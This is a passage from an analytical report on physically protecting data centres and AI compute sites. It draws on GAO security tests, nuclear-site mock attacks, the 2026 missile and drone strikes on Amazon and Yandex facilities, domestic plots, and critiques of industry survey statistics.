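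Staff at veterans' medical centres did worse. In tests for GAO's *Facility Security* (2026), investigators carried a prohibited weapon into 30 sites, and staff detected it at none. Only two sites had metal detectors. One wasn't in use, and officers ignored the alarm from the other, according to Government Executive's *VA security personnel aren’t detecting knives or booze* (2026). Investigators also got into non-public areas at eight of 16 sites. GAO found that staff failed most of the tests of weaknesses that the Department of Veterans Affairs had already identified in its own risk assessments.

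Medical centres have to let the public in, so these tests are a poor guide to how easily a stranger could walk into site A. But an alarm that guards ignore would be just as useless there.

Agencies also implemented less than 6 per cent of the measures that the Federal Protective Service recommended in the 2017 to 2023 fiscal years, or fewer than 1,800 of 32,000, according to GAO's *Federal Facilities* (2023). They didn't respond to more than half of the recommendations. Some refusals may have been sensible, since the rules allow an agency to accept a risk in writing. But the Interagency Security Committee couldn't tell which, because it relied on agencies' answers to a yearly questionnaire and only started verifying them in the 2023 fiscal year.

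Some of the assessments used to choose the measures were also incomplete. According to Legis1, GAO found in 2018 that the veterans' department set security levels using only three of the five required factors, leaving out the number of people and the size of the building. In another GAO review, none of four agencies fully followed the committee's process. FEDweek reported that two of them assessed vulnerabilities but not threats or consequences.

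A compute site that relied on searches could have a similar detection problem. Suppose guards searching people as they leave site B find half of the stolen disks. A second search by another team would cut the share missed from 50 to 25 per cent, but only if the two teams' mistakes were independent. Two teams with the same poor training would probably miss many of the same disks.

### Mock attacks on nuclear sites, and a real break-in

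Security at nuclear sites, as at federal buildings, is planned against a design basis threat, a written description of the attacker. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has one for sabotage and another for the theft of material that could be used in a bomb. It keeps the details secret but publishes an outline, which includes a well-trained armed group with help from an insider.

Nuclear power plants must test their guards against mock attackers at least once every three years. The attackers carry weapons that fire laser beams and try to reach equipment whose loss could damage the reactor, while a second shift of guards protects the plant from real attacks. These exercises help show whether guards who arrive in time would win, which can't be judged from alarm and response times.

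Mock attacks can make a nuclear plant look better defended than it is. Operators know the date in advance, partly because a surprise mock attack on armed guards could get someone killed. In 2003 GAO found that some plants had added guards or barriers for the exercises, and that the mock attackers lacked suitable training and realistic weapons. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has since introduced specially trained attack teams. In 2004 the Department of Energy's inspector general reported that guards at Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, had seen computer simulations of the attacks before one of their tests.

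Y-12 stores highly enriched uranium, so it needs the highest level of protection. On 28 July 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through its fences, reached the outside of the uranium store, painted slogans and hammered on the wall. The inspector general found that sensors had raised the alarm, but a camera that should have shown the intruders had been broken for months. Guards were used to false alarms, and some of those who heard the hammering thought it was maintenance work. The activists were unarmed and far weaker than the attackers the site was supposed to defeat.

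The site was in the right tier and had expensive protection, but staff had not kept that protection working. Ignoring alarms can undo much of the benefit of good sensors. In the earlier example of an intruder passing three sensors, guards five minutes away had a 90 per cent chance of interrupting him. If they check only half of the alarms, the fence's effective detection rate falls from 50 to 25 per cent and the wall's from 80 to 40 per cent. The chance of interruption falls to 1 − 0.75 × 0.6, or 55 per cent. The operator would gain more by fixing the causes of false alarms than by buying another sensor.

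### Which failures compute sites would share

Some compute sites would probably be put in the wrong tier, because grades would depend heavily on what owners declare, which an inspector can't check from outside. In the earlier budget example, protecting site C was worthwhile if the chance that it secretly held valuable weights exceeded about 16 per cent. About 42 per cent of the chemical sites with a toxic release threat misreported the area at risk. That was a different kind of mistake, so the figure isn't an estimate for AI inventories, but it is a good reason to check an inventory before using it to justify leaving a site unprotected.

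The evidence that sites fail to carry out required measures is stronger, because it comes from direct tests and from several kinds of site. Data centres have few visitors, so their guards can search each one carefully. But they get less practice at finding things than guards at federal buildings, who found more than 750,000 prohibited items in four years, or about 75 a year for each building with contract guards. A guard at site A might work there for a decade without finding a stolen disk, and could easily stop expecting one.

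Covert tests would give guards that practice and show the operator how well they do. But to be 95 per cent confident that guards miss fewer than one in ten test items, the operator would need to see them pass 29 tests in a row, which would take more than a year at two tests a month. The developer whose weights are at stake, or an outside inspector, should run the tests, because a guard company has an interest in passing.

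New threats are a more serious problem for compute sites than for substations because the value of what a compute site holds can change much faster. If a regulator took six years to revise a standard, as happened with CIP-014, it would be writing rules for data centres that no longer resembled the largest ones. It could save time by keeping the description of the attacker separate from the list of security measures, as nuclear regulators do. It could then update the description without debating every fence and camera again.

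The regulator would also have to decide which attackers are the owner's responsibility. American rules don't require nuclear power plants to have measures specifically against attack by an enemy of the United States, including a foreign government. RAND's top two security levels for AI developers are meant to withstand state operations, but only those aimed at stealing weights. For armed attacks by states, the nuclear rule is more realistic, because a developer can't be expected to run its own air defences, though it can put a roof over its transformers.

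## Military strikes on data centres in 2026

American nuclear rules leave defence against attacks by foreign states to the government, and most data centre owners have planned on the same basis. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) explains that Amazon's guards, fences, cameras and alarms are meant to keep out intruders, not missiles. Between March and October 2026, strikes hit data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Bahrain, Iran, Ukraine and Russia. Most of the damage reports come from the companies and governments involved, which had reasons to exaggerate or play down what happened.

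### Amazon's sites in the Gulf

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, and Iran struck back at Gulf states that host American bases. On 1 March Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, told customers that "objects" had struck a data centre in the UAE and started a fire. During the fire, the fire department shut off the site's power, including its backup generators, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*.

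A day later, AWS said drones had directly hit two sites in the UAE, and another had come down close enough to a site in Bahrain to damage it. W.Media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes* quotes AWS as saying that the strikes damaged structures, disrupted power and led to water damage from firefighting.

AWS divides each region into at least three availability zones, which are separate groups of data centres meant to fail independently. The zones are up to 100 kilometres apart, so a single fire or flood is unlikely to reach two of them. The March strikes seriously impaired two of the three zones in the UAE. Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026) reported that banking, payments, delivery apps and business software failed across the region.

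On 2 March, the software company Red Hat advised its customers in the UAE region to restore their systems from remote backups in another region, ideally in Europe (*AWS Outage*, 2026). A customer whose only backup was in Bahrain would have been relying on another region under attack.

AWS warned from the start that recovery would take a long time, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). In April, disruption to a second zone in Bahrain took that whole region offline. On 15 September, AWS announced that it could not restore anything customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). AWS was still working on the other two UAE zones but gave no date for reopening either region. Most customers had already moved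 elsewhere, using backups or data they could still reach.

In March AP described the disruption as local and limited compared with earlier AWS software failures, which had spread around the world. That was true of the first few days, but physical damage can take longer to fix than a configuration error, which engineers can reverse. AWS was still replacing damaged equipment in the UAE more than six months after the strikes.

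### Iran's reasons and its later threats

Iran's Fars news agency said the attack on the Bahrain site was deliberate and meant to identify the role of such centres in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. Fortune notes that the American military runs some work on AWS, including its use of Anthropic's AI model Claude for some intelligence functions. An attacker can treat all AWS buildings as targets without knowing which ones host that work.

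The British defence institute RUSI thinks it highly likely that Iran also meant to hit the UAE sites. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* points out that Iran had been hitting other Gulf targets fairly precisely and that its drones can easily hit something as large as a data centre.

On 11 March a news outlet linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard published a list of 29 "tech targets" in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the UAE. The targets belonged to Amazon, Microsoft, IBM, Palantir, Google, Nvidia and Oracle, according to *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, a commentary from CSIS, a Washington research group. AWS's three Middle East regions were in the UAE, Bahrain and Israel, all countries on the list. The same day, a strike hit a data centre in Tehran linked to Bank Sepah and disrupted salary payments to Iranian forces.

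Some of Iran's later claims are doubtful. The Guard said in April that it had "attacked and destroyed" Amazon's Bahrain site, according to Ynetnews' *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens more attacks*. AWS reported that a second Bahrain zone failed that month, which gives the claim some support. In July the Guard used the same words about another strike on Amazon in Bahrain, but AWS's public status page did not confirm it, according to W.Media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026). The Guard also claimed to have hit an Oracle data centre in Dubai, but Dubai's media office called that false, according to China Daily (2026).

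### Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres

Russia's defence ministry announced strikes on two Kyiv data centres on 11 and 12 September and on one belonging to the mobile operator Vodafone on 27 September. Kommersant's *Сервисы попали под удар* (2026) reports the ministry's claims that Ukrainian forces used the second site and that the Vodafone site carried military intelligence. As in the Gulf, the attacker justified hitting a commercial building by citing its military customers.

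The campaign grew in late September. Attacks since 23 September had damaged or destroyed data centres belonging to at least eight Ukrainian companies, according to the October Tom's Hardware article *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers*. Russian strikes in September also cut off internet access for 100,000 households. A Ukrainian official said the country's network was highly decentralised but told users to expect local disruption.

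The hosting company MiroHost lost its Kyiv data centre in an attack on 23 September. Its staff were in a shelter elsewhere, and only about one customer in 20 was affected. The company had already reserved enough computing capacity in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia to cover for its Ukrainian equipment, according to *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The customer figure comes from MiroHost's president and has no independent check, but the case illustrates how little losing one building may matter to a company that has prepared for it.

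### Three Yandex sites in four days

In October, drones hit three of the five large data centres that belong to Yandex, Russia's biggest technology company. The capacities in the table come from Kommersant's *В наших стойках выбыло* (2026).

| Site | Date | Capacity | What Yandex confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sasovo | 8 October | About 12 MW | A fire; all work stopped |
| Kaluga | 9 October | 63 MW | Several modules completely disabled |
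| Vladimir | 11 October | About 40 MW | Damaged infrastructure; all work stopped |

Yandex reported no injuries at any of the sites.

Accounts differ on the dates of the strikes on Yandex's data centres. UA.News' *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers* puts Kaluga first, on the night of 8 October, then Sasovo on the 9th and Vladimir on the 10th. The accounts may differ partly because night raids began on one date and ended on the next. But Kommersant's *Что известно об атаке БПЛА на дата-центр «Яндекса»* reports that Yandex's cloud service warned of a power failure in the Sasovo zone at 1:44 a.m. on 8 October, so Sasovo was almost certainly hit first.

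Accounts also differ on how much capacity Yandex lost. *Атаки дронов на дата-центры России усугубили дефицит мощностей* (2026) estimates the loss at about 115 megawatts. That is the sum of the three capacities in the table, so it appears to count all of Kaluga. Because part of that site kept running, the true loss was probably smaller.

It was unclear at first whether the drones at Sasovo were aimed at Yandex. The data centre is on the grounds of Sasta, a machine-tool maker that supplies Russia's defence industry and has been under British sanctions since 2024, according to Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack*. But Kommersant calls Sasta a former plant, which would make it a less likely target. Hits on two more Yandex sites within three days make it more likely that Yandex was the target. President Zelensky did not explicitly claim the Sasovo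 strike, but he said that Russia had been hitting Ukraine's data centres and that Ukraine responds "in mirror-like fashion", according to Cybernews' *Drone attack takes another Yandex data center offline* (2026).

### What happened to the supercomputers

Yandex trained its AI models on three supercomputers, two at Sasovo and one at Vladimir. UA.News, citing the Russian outlet T-Invariant, reported that the strikes might have knocked out all three. Tom's Hardware wrote that the two at Sasovo were unlikely to have survived, given the size of the fire. Yandex had not yet described their condition.

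On 26 October Yandex said that all three supercomputers were undamaged. It had already removed them from the old sites and was installing them at new ones, according to *«Яндекс» спас свои суперкомпьютеры* (2026). No outsider has publicly confirmed this, and Yandex had a reason to reassure investors. But the earlier report was also unconfirmed, and the two accounts partly agree, because even intact machines are out of service in a building with no power.

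If Yandex's account is right, the strikes left its main training machines unusable for at least two weeks but did not destroy them. Losing the machines entirely would have been much worse, because under sanctions a Russian company could need two years to replace a supercomputer.

Smoke from a fire can also damage equipment that the flames never reach. Some data centres cool their servers with outside air, and if they keep drawing it in during a roof fire, they will draw in smoke too. Soot can corrode connectors or cause short circuits, so staff may have to clean and test racks before switching them back on. Satellite pictures showed fire damage on the Sasovo roof, according to UA.News' *Yandex cannot specify a timeline for the restoration of its data centers*. Yandex blamed its permanent data losses on critical equipment damage and missing backups but didn't specify whether soot, fire or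 water caused the damage, so it isn't clear whether soot did much harm there.

### Losing one site and losing three

The Sasovo strike caused many failures at other companies, but Yandex kept its main consumer services running and moved work to other zones. It limited customers' ability to start new cloud servers because the remaining sites didn't have enough spare capacity to replace Sasovo immediately, according to MK's *«Железное сердце» под ударом* (2026). After the Vladimir strike, Yandex declared its cloud in emergency mode, called what was left "unstable" and told customers to use any other recovery plans they had. The third strike disrupted more than 80 services, according to Free Press Journal's *Drones Strike Third Yandex Data Centre, Disrupts 80+ Services Across Russia*.

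A person familiar with Yandex's systems told the news outlet The Bell that losing one data centre need not be critical, losing two creates serious problems, and losing three could endanger core services. A hypothetical company with five equal sites, each running at 80 per cent of capacity, would follow the same pattern. If it loses one site, the other four can carry all the work. If it loses two, the remaining three can carry 75 per cent of the work, and if it loses three, the remaining two can carry half.

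Operators often plan as if sites fail independently, which is reasonable for fires but not for a military campaign. Suppose an operator has five sites, each with a 1.2 per cent chance of being lost in a given year. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing three or more in the same year is about 1 in 59,000. If the risk comes instead from a military campaign that has a 2 per cent chance of happening that year, and each site would then have a 60 per cent chance of being lost, the chance of losing three or more rises to about 1 in 73. Assessing the sites one at a time would not reveal this difference, because each site's yearly chance of being lost is 1.2 per cent in both cases.

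Yandex restored access to its key services by the end of October. On 10 November it reported that it had recovered 97.16 per cent of cloud customers' data and lost the other 2.84 per cent. Customers who used its backup tools lost nothing, according to TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes* (2026). Yandex had kept copies of each file in its consumer storage service at different sites. By 30 November it had not confirmed any case in which every copy of a file was lost, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026).

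These are the company's own figures, and it has an interest in blaming customers who had no backups. But they fit what AWS reported in the Gulf, where the data at risk was held in only one place.

### What location changed

All three Yandex sites were within reach of Ukrainian drones, so spreading work among them gave little protection against this attacker. Moving a site a few hundred kilometres might not have helped either, because later in October drones reached a Sberbank data centre in the Saratov region and one owned by the internet company VK in the Leningrad region. A former head of Yandex's Ukrainian business estimated that about 80 per cent of Russia's data centres are in and around Moscow, which is also within range, according to TV3's *Ukrainos dronai privertė Rusiją ieškoti slėptuvių*.

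Training is easier to move away from a threat than inference because it doesn't need to be near users. A developer could put site A in another country and keep only inference sites like site B close to users. The developer would then have to trust that country with its model weights.

A strike can damage a data centre without being aimed at it or hitting it directly. If the drones at Sasovo were aimed at Sasta, Yandex lost a data centre because of the company next door. In Bahrain, a drone that landed nearby did enough damage to disrupt AWS. An assessor should therefore ask what an enemy might want to hit near a site, as well as who might want to hit the site itself. Strikes can also affect people who live nearby. The Vladimir strikes damaged local substations and left residents in parts of the city without power.

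Air defences were active on the nights of the Sasovo and Vladimir strikes. Russia's defence ministry claimed 399 drones shot down on the first night and 479 on the second, but the governor of Ryazan, the region around Sasovo, reported only two over his region. These totals are a poor guide to how well any one building was protected, because nobody has published how many drones were heading for Yandex, and a few that get through can badly damage a large data centre. Two more large Yandex sites near Moscow had not been hit by mid-October, which could mean that they had stronger air defences or that Ukraine had not targeted them.

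The sites in a cloud region are close enough to exchange data quickly, but this closeness also meant that all of AWS's UAE zones were in a country under attack. MiroHost had backup capacity in other countries that were not at war. A backup site outside the conflict protects better against a military campaign than several more zones inside it.

Secrecy could give data centres only limited protection. According to The Insider's *Drones attack two Yandex data centers in two days*, the news outlet Verstka found that Yandex had blurred four of its data centres on its own maps, though it isn't known whether it did so before the strikes. But Yandex had publicised these sites for years.

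### Moving, burying and reserving capacity

Yandex opened a new cloud zone in 13 days, a job that usually takes months. It did not disclose the location, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost*. Yandex also began turning on backups by default for new virtual machines. Its taxi service now has three plans for working with different levels of resources, and drivers have started taking orders by phone and receiving addresses by text message. These measures reduce the loss if a building is destroyed, but they do not make it harder to destroy.

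Yandex also arranged for three rival cloud companies, including VK, to take in its customers quickly. A week after the Vladimir strike, a drone hit a VK data centre. VK said its services kept running, but customers who rent from a competitor in the same country may still be exposed to the same risk.

The vice-president of one cloud company reported growing interest in Kazakhstan among Russian businesses, and two unnamed industry sources told Kommersant that some firms had already begun moving there. Ukraine was moving some of its digital infrastructure underground. In Russia, the telecommunications company Rostelecom was developing underground data centres, and the governor of Kemerovo, a coal-mining region in Siberia, offered disused mines as sites.

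On 25 October Kommersant reported that Russia's digital ministry had approved recommendations that put data centres into three tiers:

- K1 sites are strategic, and damage to one could disrupt key state functions for an hour or more.
- K2 sites support important regional or industry systems, and damage could disrupt them for four hours or more.
- K3 sites are corporate, and damage would mainly hurt the company.

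Under the scheme described in *Стратегические российские дата-центры предложили прятать под землёй* (2026), new K1 sites should preferably go underground, K2 sites can be in solid buildings above ground, and ordinary surface buildings are enough for K3. The scheme takes account of location, including distance to the border, airfields, energy sites and major transport hubs, unlike the power thresholds in British and Singaporean law.

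The highest tier's main measure does not help existing buildings. The ministry recommends making these harder to see from the air and adding layers of defence, such as reinforced structures and jamming equipment. The Insider's *Russian government urges strategic data centers to move underground* reported that operators had already begun to install anti-drone nets. Industry participants expected the measures to raise prices by up to about 10 per cent. An investor quoted in TechRadar's *Ryssland vill kamouflera sina datacenter för att skydda dem mot bombningar* (2026) thought it worth adding 5 to 10 per cent to a site's cost to avoid losing 87 per cent of its value. That comparison leaves out how likely an attack is. On his figures, and ignoring the cost of downtime, a measure that costs 10 per cent and always works pays for itself only if the chance of such a loss over the site's life is more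 than about 11 per cent.

On 2 November President Putin also ordered owners of non-state data centres to keep 10 per cent of their capacity in reserve and hand it over within 24 hours of a request, according to Tom's Hardware's *Putin demands Russian data centers supply capacity to the state*. Kommersant puts the capacity of all Russian data centres, including the state's own, at about 1.8 gigawatts, so the reserve would be less than 180 megawatts. That could still be more than Yandex lost. But the reserve is for services the state considers essential, and Russia was already 150 to 200 megawatts short of capacity before the strikes, so ordinary customers could have less spare capacity to turn to after the next attack.

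### Who bears the loss

After the second strike, Yandex added a section to its user agreements that excludes liability for events beyond its control, including drone attacks. It said many of its services already had such terms and it was making them consistent. The online retailers Wildberries and Ozon, whose warehouses drones had also hit, had rewritten their terms in advance to exclude liability, according to CNews' *Украинские БПЛА атаковали ЦОД «Яндекса»* (2026).

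Such a clause is understandable, because a cloud company can't control a war. But it gives the company less reason to pay for roofs, screens or spare capacity, and leaves customers to judge a risk that the company understands better than they do. A customer could reasonably ask for a lower price, or for proof that its backup is in another region.

Russian commentators disagreed about who should pay for protection. Denis Kuskov of the research firm TelecomDaily wanted the law to require owners to install at least protective netting. The lawyer Sarkis Darbinyan argued that defending against missiles and drones is the state's job, and that Russia's new power to take over poorly protected infrastructure shifts the responsibility to business. Both have a point, because owners can put netting over their cooling units but have no control over where the army places its air defences.

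CSIS wants the United States to treat attacks on critical American companies as attacks on the country, share more intelligence with them and consider acting as a backup insurer if their policies exclude war. Government insurance would help companies rebuild, but cheap cover could also encourage them to build in dangerous places.

The strikes have cast doubt on large AI projects in the Gulf. In May 2025 OpenAI was expected to take about 1 gigawatt of a planned 5-gigawatt campus in the UAE. No lease had been signed by September 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*. The war may explain the delay, but OpenAI might also have had commercial reasons to wait. Officials have hinted at underground sites, and drone defences are another option, but no revised design for the campus has been published.

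### Setting tiers with a few wartime cases

The Yandex strikes are good evidence that a site's importance depends on which other sites are still working. Vladimir mattered more on 11 October than on 7 October because Yandex had lost Sasovo and part of Kaluga in between. A grade based on Vladimir alone would not have reflected this change. Operators should grade sites that support the same service as a group, and raise the grades of the remaining sites as soon as one is lost.

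Sasovo is also a reason not to grade data centres by power. It was the smallest of the three sites by Kommersant's figures, yet it held two of Yandex's three supercomputers. The argument is weaker if Sasovo's maximum power supply was 53 megawatts, as RBC-Ukraine's *Дрони вдарили по найбільшому дата-центрі "Яндексу" в Росії* reports, but a regulator would then have to decide which figure to use.

The strikes don't show whether graded security works better than one standard for every site. Russia published its tiers only after the attacks, and in early October an industry source said that the existing requirements were vague and that each operator interpreted them according to its own understanding and budget. Nobody has compared similar sites with different levels of protection. The shift in drone attacks from Yandex to Sberbank and VK isn't clear evidence of displacement, because nobody has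 shown that Yandex's remaining sites had become harder to hit.

An operator in a peaceful country also can't use these cases to estimate its probability of being attacked, because sites that an enemy considered and rejected don't make the news as damaged ones do. A war in one region might reasonably lead an operator there to redo its whole security plan, but it would be a poor reason for operators in Ohio to move every data centre underground.

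None of the strikes is known to have hit a training campus close to the size of site A. Yandex could move three supercomputers in a few weeks, but moving the chips from a 500-megawatt campus would be a far larger job, and few other buildings would have enough power for them.

The public reports describe damage and lost service, not theft. But an evacuation gives thieves and spies an opening, because staff have to rush drives and servers out of a damaged building with broken doors and cameras that no longer work. A developer with secret model weights at site A would need to plan before an attack how to guard the lorries and record every drive that leaves.

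## Incidents, warnings and surveys in countries at peace

Most security tiers rest partly on an estimate of the chance of an attack, and an operator in Ohio can't base that estimate on experience in Kyiv or Bahrain. In a country at peace, the evidence consists of a few criminal cases, warnings from police and intelligence offices, and surveys of people in the industry. The criminal cases are the most useful because police and courts have checked at least some of the facts, but there are too few to calculate a yearly rate.

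### The plot against an Amazon data centre

The best-documented case began when a member of the public reported alarming posts on a militia group's forum, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Man Arrested After Failed AWS Bomb Plot*. The FBI traced the posts to a 28-year-old Texan. In January 2021 he told a confidential source that he planned to blow up an Amazon data centre. The source later introduced him to an undercover FBI employee posing as an explosives dealer. On 8 April the Texan collected inert devices that he thought were bombs, loaded them into his car and was arrested minutes later. He pleaded guilty, and in October a judge sentenced him to 10 years in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Sentenced to 10 Years for Plotting to Attack Data Centers*.

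He chose his target by reputation, hoping to "kill off about 70% of the internet" and believing that the FBI and the CIA used the servers. Loudoun Now's *Texas Man Pleads Guilty in Ashburn Data Center Attack Plot* (2021) links the 70 per cent to a phrase that leaders in Loudoun County, Virginia, had used for decades to promote the area. A grade based only on what a site holds would not account for this reputation, although the American building score gives points for symbolism.

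The plot never tested the data centre's fences or guards, because the FBI stopped it more than a thousand miles away. It is also hard to count, because the source offered to help the man get explosives and nobody knows whether he would have found any on his own. The case would appear in a count of plots for 2021 but not in a count of attacks.

### Cases from 2026

On 21 June 2026 police in Mesa, Arizona, found an injured man inside a fenced substation. They said he had been tampering with high-voltage equipment and that they didn't know why. The utility reported no power cuts (FOX 10 Phoenix's *Suspect electrocuted while tampering with Mesa utility substation, police say*). Five months later, prosecutors announced charges against a 23-year-old. They allege that he was trying to install an improvised explosive device and that an explosion and fire caused $148,000 of damage (FOX 10 Phoenix's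 *Man accused of causing explosion at Mesa SRP substation*).

The substation serves data centres at a nearby technology park, and the trial is due to start in March 2027, according to KJZZ's *AZ man faces 5 felony charges* (2026). Prosecutors have not publicly given a motive. A researcher listing attacks would have recorded this one as tampering in July and as an alleged bombing in December. Whether it belongs on a list of attacks on data centres may depend on the evidence at trial.

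Other violence in 2026 was aimed at people. KPBS's *El Centro resident arrested for allegedly making online threats* (2026) reports that in early April someone fired 13 shots at the front door of a city councilmember in Indiana and left a note reading "No Data Centers". The councilmember, who serves in Indianapolis, had backed a local data centre. Days later, a man threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. KPBS reports that he tried to break into OpenAI's headquarters the same morning, carrying kerosene and an anti-AI manifesto.

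Later that month, deputies in California's Imperial County arrested a 22-year-old accused of threatening a data centre developer on Facebook. The arrest came during a dispute over a planned 950,000-square-foot complex next to a residential neighbourhood. In Italy, police arrested a 26-year-old in Rome on 3 April on suspicion of preparing terrorist acts inspired by the Unabomber, who waged a bombing campaign against technology in the United States. According to ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, the suspect allegedly encouraged attacks on major institutions, a much wider category than data centres.

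The attacks on the homes of the councilmember and Altman are evidence that a few people are angry enough about AI or data centres to use violence. That is a reason to include such people in a threat assessment, but the attacks can't be used to calculate how often they will attack a building. A taller fence at site A would not have protected either victim. Nobody has shown that the attackers chose homes because data centres were too well guarded, so these cases aren't evidence of displacement.

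A warehouse fire with no connection to AI is a useful comparison. Prosecutors accuse a 29-year-old man of burning down the 1.2-million-square-foot building in Ontario, California, on 7 April, at a cost of about $500 million (WHIO's *Man facing federal charges for allegedly setting massive fire that destroyed warehouse* (2026)). He allegedly complained about low pay in a video. The comparison is loose because a server hall contains less fuel than a warehouse full of paper goods. But an assessor who listed only spies, thieves and extremists as possible attackers at site A would miss someone with a grievance about pay.

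### What police and federal agencies have said

In December 2025 an intelligence office within the Philadelphia police warned other forces that domestic extremists were "likely interested in targeting" AI data centres in the region. The Intercept (2026), which obtained the confidential bulletin, reports that the office based it on a search of online comments by critics of AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also reports that the police monitored criticism of data centres on social media.

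Interest in a target does not imply the ability to attack it, and angry comments are weak evidence of either intent or capability. Suppose that 100,000 people post hostile comments about data centres and five of them are planning an attack. A search that flags 80 per cent of the planners and 1 per cent of everyone else would flag four planners and about 1,000 other people, so fewer than one in 200 of those flagged would be planning an attack. The 2021 plot did come to light through online posts, but a reader had noticed something specific and reported it.

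*Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) cites security professionals who said the FBI had increased its contact with data centre owners about physical and digital threats. The head of a group through which technology companies share threat information said its data centre members talk regularly to the FBI's office in Northern Virginia. The public account of these contacts doesn't show whether the FBI named a particular danger or gave general advice. The group's head also said that CISA had been largely silent since a partial government shutdown began. CISA had been studying how data centre failures could spread to sectors such as healthcare, but the shutdown stopped that work.

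In the most serious federal warning, CISA, the National Security Agency and the FBI concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group, Volt Typhoon, had positioned itself inside American infrastructure networks so that it could disrupt them in a crisis. Police1 cautions that this isn't evidence of a physical threat to any particular data centre. It advises police to learn which sites are in their area without treating each one as an imminent target, and to distinguish lawful opposition from credible threats.

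The American Security Project writes that protesters and anti-AI groups have launched homemade explosives at outdoor equipment such as generators. It gives no place, date or number of attacks, and cites an article that WIRED published on 26 May 2026 about law enforcement warnings. The article came out almost four weeks before the Mesa explosion, so it can't be about that case. The claim should not raise any site's tier without an identified incident.

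### The survey behind the 61 per cent

The American Security Project also writes that 61 per cent of professionals surveyed by AFCOM, an association for people who work in data centres, now cite physical security as a leading threat to American data centres, up from 40 per cent in 2024. But according to *The New Front Line* (Kleyman, 2026), the category in AFCOM's survey was "human threats", internal or external. That could include an employee who is tricked by a fraudulent email or who steals files electronically.

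Respondents to the previous year's survey could each name five top concerns, according to AFCOM's *Ninth Annual State of the Data Center Industry Report*. If the 2026 question had the same format, 61 per cent is the share who named human threats among their top five. The earlier results show that most of the rise happened between 2024 and 2025, before the strikes in the Gulf and the violence of April 2026.

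| Concern | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | 54% | 60% |
| Human threats | 40% | 57% |
| Attacks that flood a network with traffic | 25% | 47% |
| Stolen or lost data | 28% | 43% |

All four concerns rose, with the average respondent naming about 1.5 of them in 2024 and 2.1 in 2025. People may have become more worried in general, or AFCOM may have changed the question or surveyed different people. The rise in concern about human threats therefore doesn't show that the danger from intruders is growing.

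AFCOM's *2026 State of Data Center Executive Summary* (2026) page describes the respondents as data centre professionals but doesn't give their number. The sample size matters because human threats came only three percentage points ahead of ransomware. With 200 randomly chosen respondents, each figure would have a margin of error of about seven points, and even with 1,000 it would be about three.

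The people behind the survey have an interest in its results. AFCOM runs it with Data Center World, a trade show that sells exhibition space. Kleyman, who writes the report, is the show's programme chair, and his article promotes a session there on physical and cyber threats. The answers may still be accurate. AFCOM also found that 84 per cent of respondents had changed their physical security requirements in the past one to two years, which is more informative because it concerns what people did. But a company may tighten its rules because customers or insurers asked it to, even if it has had no intruders. Kleyman's example of a data centre building destroyed outside a war is a 2021 fire in Strasbourg, not an attack.

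Uptime Institute's *Cybersecurity incidents grow costlier amid persistent complexity* (2025) gives more detail about its methods. Uptime, which certifies data centres, had 981 respondents and publishes the wording of each question and the number of people who answered it. Its headline finding is that incidents costing more than $50 million appeared for the first time in 2025. Readers can see from the published figures that these made up 1 per cent of 162 answers, or one or two people. The survey covers cyber incidents, so it doesn't supply the missing data on break-ins.

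### Are insiders five times as common?

The American Security Project writes that insiders cause five times as many breaches as outsiders. Its endnote cites a 2025 IBM report as "Cost of a Data Center Breach". IBM's annual report covers data breaches, in which organisations of many kinds lose information, not break-ins at data centres. IBM also sells security products and services.

The American Security Project gives no counts behind the ratio and doesn't define an insider. Most breaches might involve an insider if the term includes employees who click on a malicious link, but the share would be much smaller if it includes only those who mean harm.

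An operator could not work out how much to spend from this ratio, even if it were accurate, because it doesn't show how often breaches happen or how much each one costs. Five insider breaches for every external one could mean five a year or five a century. If each insider breach cost $1 million and each external one $20 million, outsiders would cause four times the total loss with a fifth as many breaches. The reason to protect site B against insiders is that badge holders can already get past most of its barriers, whatever the ratio.

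### Missing reports and interested witnesses

No general American rule requires a data centre owner to report a trespasser. According to Bloomberg Government, data centre companies may have to disclose some incidents under more than 50 state data breach laws, or under federal rules such as those for publicly traded companies. An intruder who fled before reaching a server would probably not have to be reported under any of these laws or rules. Owners also have good reasons not to disclose intrusions voluntarily, because doing so might drive away customers or help other intruders.

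Under-reporting makes incidents look rarer than they are, and changes in reporting can create a false trend. If there are 50 intrusions every year and owners disclose one in five, the public record shows 10. If a new law or a few alarming headlines then raise disclosure to two in five, the record shows 20, and intrusions appear to have doubled even though there are still 50 a year.

Security companies see more incidents than the public does, but they also profit from concern about them. An executive at Salute, which provides guards and security technology to data centres, told Bloomberg Government in April 2026 that he had seen "an incredible uptick" in inquiries. He was probably right, since drones had hit Amazon's sites the month before. But a rise in inquiries shows only that customers are more worried, and they may not have had any more intruders than before.

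### How little a quiet decade proves

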